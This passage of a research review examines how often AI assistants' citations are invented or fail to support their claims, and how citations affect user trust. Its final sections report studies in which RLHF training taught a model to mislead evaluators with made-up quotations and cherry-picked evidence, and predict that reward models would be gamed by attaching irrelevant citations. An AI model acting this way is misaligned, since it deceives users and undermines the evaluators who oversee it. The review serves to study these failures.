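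Older judges of this kind read only the snippets that a search engine returns, so they miss evidence deep in a document. This one fetches the full text but keeps only the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, so it may still miss support elsewhere in a long paper.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge read the whole response and failed it if it contained an invented package, import or function.

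### What search fixed

The researchers tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of responses that failed.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 thinking, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
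| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Without programming, which doesn't test citations, the average fell from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

The high rates without search don't mean that most of the models' claims were false. A model that can't search has to recall both the fact and a source for it, so a true claim fails if the model misremembers the source. An agent that never searches therefore has good reason not to offer citations.

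In two cases, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on programming, the rate was slightly higher with search (by 2.1 and 3.3 points). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to high, without search, lowered its rate on the law questions by about 8 points. So search probably did no harm in these cases, but it didn't visibly help either. Without search, GPT-5.2 already did much better on law than on research or medicine, so it had less room to improve.

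### Real papers that don't contain the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that with search, the source was missing or wrong for only 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims and 7.0% of Opus's. But the cited source failed to support the claim 51.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus.

These figures overlap, because a claim that cites a nonexistent paper also counts as unsupported. Subtracting the claims with a bad source from all the failures leaves the claims whose source was real and correctly described but didn't support them.

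| Research questions | Source missing or wrong | Real source, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, search on | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer missing or wrong sources, but almost half of its claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. That figure slightly understates the improvement, because more of its sources were real with search. Among claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

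Fan and colleagues think the gap between the two models comes from the kinds of sources each cited. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. Opus much more often cited encyclopedias and similar pages, which it could read. If that is right, GPT-5.2 was citing papers after seeing little more than a title and a summary. A citation to an encyclopedia page the model has read is worth more than one to a research paper it hasn't, even though an expert would normally prefer the paper as a source.

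### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students checked about 120 claims from ten answers to the research questions, which took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The automatic judge matched their final labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the best-known older judge, which uses only search snippets. The new judge matched the students on whether the source was real 97% of the time.

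The judge therefore got about one in eight of the harder decisions wrong, by the students' standard. If all of those errors had counted against the models, the true rates of unsupported claims would be about 12 points lower. Fewer than one in five of Opus's research claims would be unsupported, and about two in five of GPT-5.2's. The errors probably go in both directions, so the real correction should be smaller.

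In conversations about law, research and medicine, citations tended to fail more often with each turn. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. The models generate each reply from the whole conversation so far, so they may reuse an earlier incorrect reference as if it were correct. A test with only one question per conversation would not detect either problem.

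OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which probably do better. The failure rate without search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning switched off.

### Audits of products people use

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), the usual baseline for live products. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The first figure is lower partly because a sentence with no citation counts as a failure. Sparrow's higher figure of 78%, from 2022, isn't directly comparable because its raters judged short answers against a single quoted passage.

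*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest recent audit of the summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Google describes these Overviews, in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, as built to show information "backed up by top web results", with links to supporting pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and Google showed an Overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

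| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim, exactly or loosely | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the cited page describes a loop around it) |
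| The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

About one claim in nine lacked proper support. Because an Overview contains about 13 claims on average, 58% of Overviews had at least one such claim.

Two people checked 100 of the automatic verdicts, 20 of each type, and agreed with 98, including all 60 failures. In the other two, the model had rated the support too highly.

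The 11% figure may still be too high. The researchers did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. Some Overviews that cited these sites also made claims that the other cited pages contradicted or did not mention. If all those claims were correct, the overall rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused a smaller problem. Only 48% of climate claims had support, mostly because the weather pages had changed before the researchers downloaded them.

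The method was also lenient, because a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim went to a different page. HALLUHARD checked each claim against its own citation and used harder questions, so its 30% for Opus and the 11% for Google don't show that Google's system is more reliable.

Better sources would not necessarily fix the problem. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and how well the Overviews represented them. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, which seems inconsistent with Google's description. But those domains scored slightly higher for credibility than the ones that did appear.

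Other audits focus on news. For Columbia Journalism Review's test, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. The tools had to name the headline, publisher, date and web address. This should have been easy, because the researchers chose only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools invented links, cited copies of articles on other sites, and usually guessed when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Licensing deals between some publishers and the AI companies didn't guarantee accurate citations.

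Linking to a copy of an article is a less serious failure than inventing a link, since the copy may well contain the claim. It still deprives the original publisher of a reader and makes it harder for the user to judge where the information came from.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, and a significant problem of some kind in 45%. These are percentages of answers rather than claims, so the fairest comparison is with the 58% of Google's Overviews that had at least one unsupported claim. The journalists counted only problems they considered serious, which lowers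 their rate.

### Tests through the API may not describe the product

Fan and colleagues accessed the models through an API, but most people use an app or website, which may cite different pages for the same question.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, asked the ChatGPT website 80 questions, 20 times each, then did the same through OpenAI's API with the corresponding models. Only 16% (for GPT-5.3) and 23% (for GPT-5.5) of the pages the API cited were among those ChatGPT had cited in any of its 20 answers. The researchers then combined every page the API had found with five pages of Google results for each question, but this larger collection still contained only 28% and 26% of the pages ChatGPT cited. It included about half of the websites ChatGPT cited, so the API often led to the same site but a different article.

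Some of this mismatch would also occur between two sets of ChatGPT runs. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only about 30% of the pages it found in either run appeared in both. Combining 20 runs evens out some of this variation, but the study doesn't report how well one set of ChatGPT runs would have predicted another. The study also counts pages that ChatGPT grouped under a citation without showing them separately, and the API has no obvious way to match those pages.

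Two other studies also found differences between the citations from chat products and those from APIs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat interface with an API on two safety tests. On the social bias test, only 4% of all the cited URLs appeared in both. *Sources of Truth* (2026) sent 1,140 mental health questions to three products and to their companies' APIs. The products gave no citation in 7.3% of their answers, and the APIs in 19.8%.

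OpenAI accounted for most of that second gap. ChatGPT left out citations in 14.5% of its answers, compared with 49.7% for GPT-5.4 mini through the API, where the model decided whether to search. The mini model is small and may not be the one that answered ChatGPT users, so the difference may be due more to the model than to the interface. Google's API model behaved much more like Google's product.

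A failure rate measured through the API is only a rough guide to what someone using the ChatGPT app will see. This evidence doesn't show whether ChatGPT's citations support claims better or worse than the API's, because two agents can cite different pages that are equally good.

### Where the invented links come from

When an agent can search, it takes most of its links directly from the results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the model's stored knowledge supplied only a small share of cited addresses, from under 1% to 5% depending on the platform. This helps explain why search cut bad references so sharply in HALLUHARD. Search doesn't eliminate them, because *Characterizing Web Search* found invented addresses both among links the models had recalled and among those classed as coming from search results.

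A developer can catch most invented links with a simple program that checks whether each cited address was in the search results and still opens. Unsupported claims are harder to catch, because doing so requires reading and understanding the cited page.

### Citing a page the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues argue that citations should be faithful, which requires the cited page to have helped cause the answer as well as agree with it. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting pages, so their citations are unfaithful by design. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that reads the pages before answering also cites pages that didn't help cause its answer.

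The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite sources in its answers. The model received a question and five Wikipedia passages, and wrote a cited answer. The researchers then took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase added no facts to that passage, so the model had no good reason to cite it.

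The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked that passage at random. The rate was 57% when the passage was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the second answer repeated the original statement.

The 55% is hard to interpret because a model that has already cited a passage for another statement will probably cite it again, whatever the researchers add. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small Qwen model and included a control without the added words. The model cited already-cited passages every time in the control and 79% to 90% of the time with the added words. Without the control, a researcher might think the added words had usually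 fooled the model.

This problem doesn't affect passages that the model had not cited before. Khan and Bhuyan found that citations moved to such passages, once altered, for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates are far below Wallat's 57%, but Khan and Bhuyan used a different model, counted all cases instead of only those where the statement reappeared, and required the altered passage to be cited for the same claim. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

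In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. The added words state half of the claim and follow a passage about the Joker, so a hurried human reader might have cited that passage too. And a changed citation doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number, or the answer may have come from its training.

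A more direct test would change the fact on the cited page and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list this as a requirement for a faithful citation but did not test it. The experiments on false pages come close, and they show that models often take answers from what they read. Post-rationalization is more likely when the page agrees with what the model already knows, as it usually would for the radius of Earth.

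If the cited page supports the claim, the user can still check it, and may not care how the model reached its answer. But a model that chooses its answer before finding a source can easily cherry-pick evidence, as OpenAI's researchers feared when they built WebGPT. The citation is also useless for tracing an error. A developer who finds a wrong answer might remove the cited page from the search index and still get the same answer with a different link.

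Training agents to find right answers doesn't appear to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, including Search-R1, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Given the same five passages, the agents moved their citations about as often as the original model did, and one did so slightly more often. The study could detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

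Rewarding an agent when its citations support its claims, as *DEEPRUBRIC* does, should reduce unsupported claims. It may not reduce post-rationalization, because a page the agent found after deciding on its answer can still support that answer.

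## What citations do to users' preferences and trust

A cited page that doesn't support a claim can still make the answer look better researched. Glaese and colleagues couldn't tell how much of Sparrow's higher trust rating came from its citations, because its answers were also more accurate. Later studies come closer to isolating the effect of citations, either by analyzing many votes or by showing people the same text with different citations.

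### One model with and without search

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where users could ask anything, get replies from two unnamed searching agents, and vote for the better reply or call it a tie. In seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries held about 24,000 conversations and cast about 12,000 votes. Users asked for a simple fact in only a fifth of the prompts. In the rest, they mostly asked for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations.

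The votes measure what users liked, which may differ from what was true. Three experts judged 100 of the same pairs and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also tested what happens when an agent can't search, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in two settings.

| Setting | Comparison | Votes for search | Votes for no search | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
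| General chat, citations hidden | Gemini with search against Gemini without | 143 | 156 | 245 |
| Search website | Various searching models against Gemini without search | 126 | 90 | 99 |

The general chat test is the better controlled of the two, because both sides used the same model and voters saw no citations. The 13-vote difference could easily be due to chance. But on factual questions, voters preferred the version with search, and Miroyan and colleagues think this is because its answers gave more precise figures, dates and names. On tasks that involved working with a text, voters leaned towards the version without search, which often used more headings and lists.

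The preference on factual questions is a little less certain than it looks. The reported p-value is 0.012, but the paper's p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double it. The researchers also looked at eight types of prompt, and a result that strong would turn up in at least one of them by chance about 18% of the time. The preference is still believable because it appeared much more strongly on the search website.

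On that website, users expected the agents to search, and the searching models won 58% of the votes that weren't ties. This comparison mixes several effects, because Gemini was compared with other companies' models as well as Google's, and only its rivals could show citations. The result is consistent with people wanting a search when they ask for one, but it doesn't show how much of the preference came from better information and how much from the links.

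### More citations, more votes

To find out what voters rewarded, Miroyan and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into scores. It gives each agent a strength, *s*, and estimates the chance that agent A beats agent B. The researchers added a term for how the two replies differed:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *βx*))

Here *x* is the normalized difference between the replies in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient *β* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If *β* is zero, the feature makes no difference. If the agents are equally strong and *x* is 1, a *β* of 0.29 gives A a 57% chance of winning instead of 50%.

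Replies with more citations tended to win. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for length. The researchers then had a language model check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, or about a 57% chance of winning in both cases. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

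Some of the irrelevant citations were close to the subject. A model might cite a page on a related topic, or state a conclusion that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter would have to read the page carefully to notice.

The researchers stress that these coefficients are correlations. A reply that makes more claims will usually contain more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, and people may like the extra detail rather than the citations. The same problem affects the finding that replies citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. One user who asked about sports news preferred a reply citing a news outlet's more recent coverage to one citing Wikipedia. That user probably wanted newer information and may not have objected to Wikipedia itself.

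Voters also didn't just count links. Reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet they generally won more votes.

### Changing only the citations

Giving people the same text with and without references can show whether the references cause a change in trust. Li and Aral (2025) included this comparison in *Human Trust in AI Search*, an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime and how often adults need vaccines. In the comparison, 814 people saw the answers without references and 785 saw the same answers with links, while the remaining participants saw other designs. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

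References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are small, and the increase in trust is less than a tenth of the typical spread in people's ratings. The evidence for that increase is also weaker than it appears in the main analysis, which counts nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. The researchers also reshuffled participants between groups to see how often chance would produce a difference this large, and this test gave a p-value of 0.03 for trust.

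On seven of the questions, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken address or an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This supports the claim that people rarely notice one bad link. Li and Aral conclude more broadly that references increase trust even when they are invented or wrong, but their test doesn't show what would happen if every link in an answer were bad.

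One answer contained a mistake that the researchers had not planned. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher public spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The title alone should have alerted readers to the mistake, yet inflation was one of only three topics on which references clearly raised trust.

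In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions. The website showed up to three sentences of each answer, followed by zero, one or five citations. The citations were pages Google had found for that answer for some participants, and random pages from earlier participants' questions for others. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

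The average trust rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust, but the difference between one and five could be due to chance. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

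Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when citations were random, but a gain of 0.13 is small enough to be chance. The citations appeared as bare numbers such as [1], and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, which they did for 9.8% of cited answers. For the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked identical. Seeing a random address would therefore have had to lower ratings by nearly 3 points to produce the whole 0.27-point gap between relevant and random citations, but answers where participants saw one still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups, so random citations may have raised trust by more than 0.13.

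People who checked a citation gave lower ratings on average. The researchers had predicted this pattern because they expected people to check answers they already doubted. Checking could also reduce trust, and the study can't separate the two explanations because participants chose whether to check. But people who had looked at a random citation trusted the agent's later answers about as much as before.

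### When sources help people reject a wrong answer

More trust is a problem only when the answer is wrong, and neither experiment measured whether citations helped people recognize wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both, and then gave their own answers.

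| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People shown only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but more than two thirds of people still accepted a wrong answer that came with sources.

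These results are compatible with the other experiments. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified its answer. Adding links to a bare answer raised that rating from 2.6 to 4.5 when Theta was right and from 2.8 to 3.9 when it was wrong. Links made answers look better, as they did in Li and Aral's study, but they helped right answers more.

They could do this because every linked page was real and relevant, and most were accurate. Someone who opened a page about Brazil's population could work out the answer. In the experiment with random citations, someone who opened the page could learn only that the source was irrelevant. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or useless links would presumably not help, and might do harm by making a wrong answer look trustworthy.

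The participants also had to commit to an answer, which gave them a reason to look at the sources. Li and Aral asked only for ratings, mostly on policy questions that a single page can't settle. Sources should therefore help most when someone needs a specific fact and the page states it, and least when the question is open-ended or the citation is wrong, as it is for about one claim in nine in Google's AI summaries.

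Current agents nearly always explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison is between the two rows of the table with explanations. Between those rows, adding sources improved people's accuracy by 1.7 points when Theta was right and 5.9 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with an agent that was right 90% of the time, sources would raise their accuracy from about 72% to 74%, but they would reach 90% by accepting everything it told them. People would probably trust such an agent more than they trusted Theta, but the calculation shows that doubting an accurate agent can lower people's accuracy too.

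Showing evidence in more detail can lower users' trust without measurably changing their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches individual claims to evidence when people ask questions about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface, a medium-sized effect, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest change in reliance.

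### How often people open the links

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked on at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that cited sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened one every time they could.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click and 20% for people who had no links. Clicking probably helped, although people who click may be more careful in general.

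*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how people used references on several commercial chatbots. Rates were highest on ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at any of its sources.

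If a user opens 12% of citations, and one in nine citations doesn't support its claim, the user will open a bad citation about once for every 75 shown. Most bad citations will go unnoticed. This assumes people choose what to open at random. They may catch more bad citations if they check the claims they find suspicious, or fewer if the bad citations are attached to the most believable claims.

All of these rates come from studies, where people may behave differently than they would at home. Kim and colleagues found different rates in different settings. In an earlier study, 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT, and the clicking rate was 64%, more than twice the rate in the online experiment. Someone looking up a drug dose for a sick child may also click more than someone paid to answer trivia.

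Counting clicks also misses other kinds of checking, such as running a Google search after reading an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US users of AI. Most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources. Survey respondents may overstate how careful they are, however.

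### Learning that an agent is often wrong

Users who don't open links might still learn from experience which agents to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this without citations. Participants answered questions on science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. It had been right in every earlier conversation with some participants and wrong in every earlier conversation with others.

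People learned which assistant to believe only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

In one experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation with an assistant. After giving four wrong answers in a row, the assistant still persuaded 61% of them on the final question. The researchers had chosen a final question that each student was unsure about, and people are also likely to ask an agent for help when they're unsure.

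Jones and colleagues instructed the assistant to be persuasive and allowed it to lie, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary agent misleads people. The result about feedback is more widely relevant. Someone who asks about a medieval king or a distant company may never find out that the answer was wrong. A good source is one of the few things that can provide that feedback immediately, but only if the person opens it.

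Warren and colleagues found a similar effect of feedback in an experiment with 5,151 people. They added sources or confidence ratings to answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Both slightly changed how people saw the chatbot at first, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of the medical answers whatever the chatbot displayed. Warren and colleagues recommend building source information into the answer itself, so that checking takes less effort.

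### What training on these votes would teach

Users' votes also matter because developers train reward models, like Sparrow's, on such judgments. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data for this, possibly combined with more objective measures such as whether citations match claims.

Without such measures, the reward model would probably learn to score replies with more citations higher. It would learn this even if people voted for the extra detail in those replies, because it is trained only to predict votes and will use any pattern that helps. If it is given the reply but not the cited pages, it cannot tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one. The agent could then raise its score by attaching a loosely related page to every sentence, which is much easier than finding a page that supports each claim. No study here trained an agent on these votes, so this is a prediction from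 the coefficients.

Encouraging agents to cite more could also make their citations less reliable. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tested systems that write long reports on Chinese law and found that those with more references generally had less reliable ones (a correlation of −0.92). The paper doesn't recommend fewer citations, since a legal report needs enough authority behind it. Checking the citations and revising the report raised the reliability score from 0.74 to 0.89, while only filtering out sources that didn't exist raised it to 0.81.

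Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence of what training on preferences can do in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, the site that later hosted Search Arena. Before and after this training, people experienced in this kind of reading judged whether the model's answer was right. They had three minutes and could consult the passage.

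After training, people accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. A second reward model, trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task, produced a similar rise, from 41% to 65%.

The model had become better at presenting evidence. Before training, the evidence it invented was sometimes nonsense or unrelated to its answer, but afterwards it was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is the cherry-picking that OpenAI's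 researchers had warned about with WebGPT.

This was a small, old model that couldn't search, and its evaluators had little time. Current developers use much stronger models and more varied rewards, so the effect may be much larger or smaller. But unlike ordinary users, the evaluators had the source text open and earned more money for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for correct answers. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong, it misled people far less often. Developers can use that reward only where they already know the answer, which rules out many of the questions people ask.

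Developers can ask raters whether the evidence supports a reply separately from asking which reply they prefer, as DeepMind did when it evaluated Sparrow. Suppose two replies make the same ten claims. The first cites supporting pages for six claims and nothing for the other four. The second has the same six citations but also cites an irrelevant page for each of the other four claims. A rater asked only which reply is better may well choose the second, because it looks fully sourced. A rater asked whether each citation supports its claim will mark six out of six for the first reply and six out of ten for the second. A developer who trains a separate reward model on those marks can penalize the irrelevant citations even if people prefer replies that include them. The score also has to count claims with no citation, or the agent will learn to cite only what is easy to support.

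A separate question works only if raters read the evidence. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators directly whether the answer was right, but they still accepted wrong answers, partly because they had three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Sparrow's raters had to read at most 500 characters of evidence. Short quotations make the question much easier to answer honestly, though they don't prevent cherry-picking.
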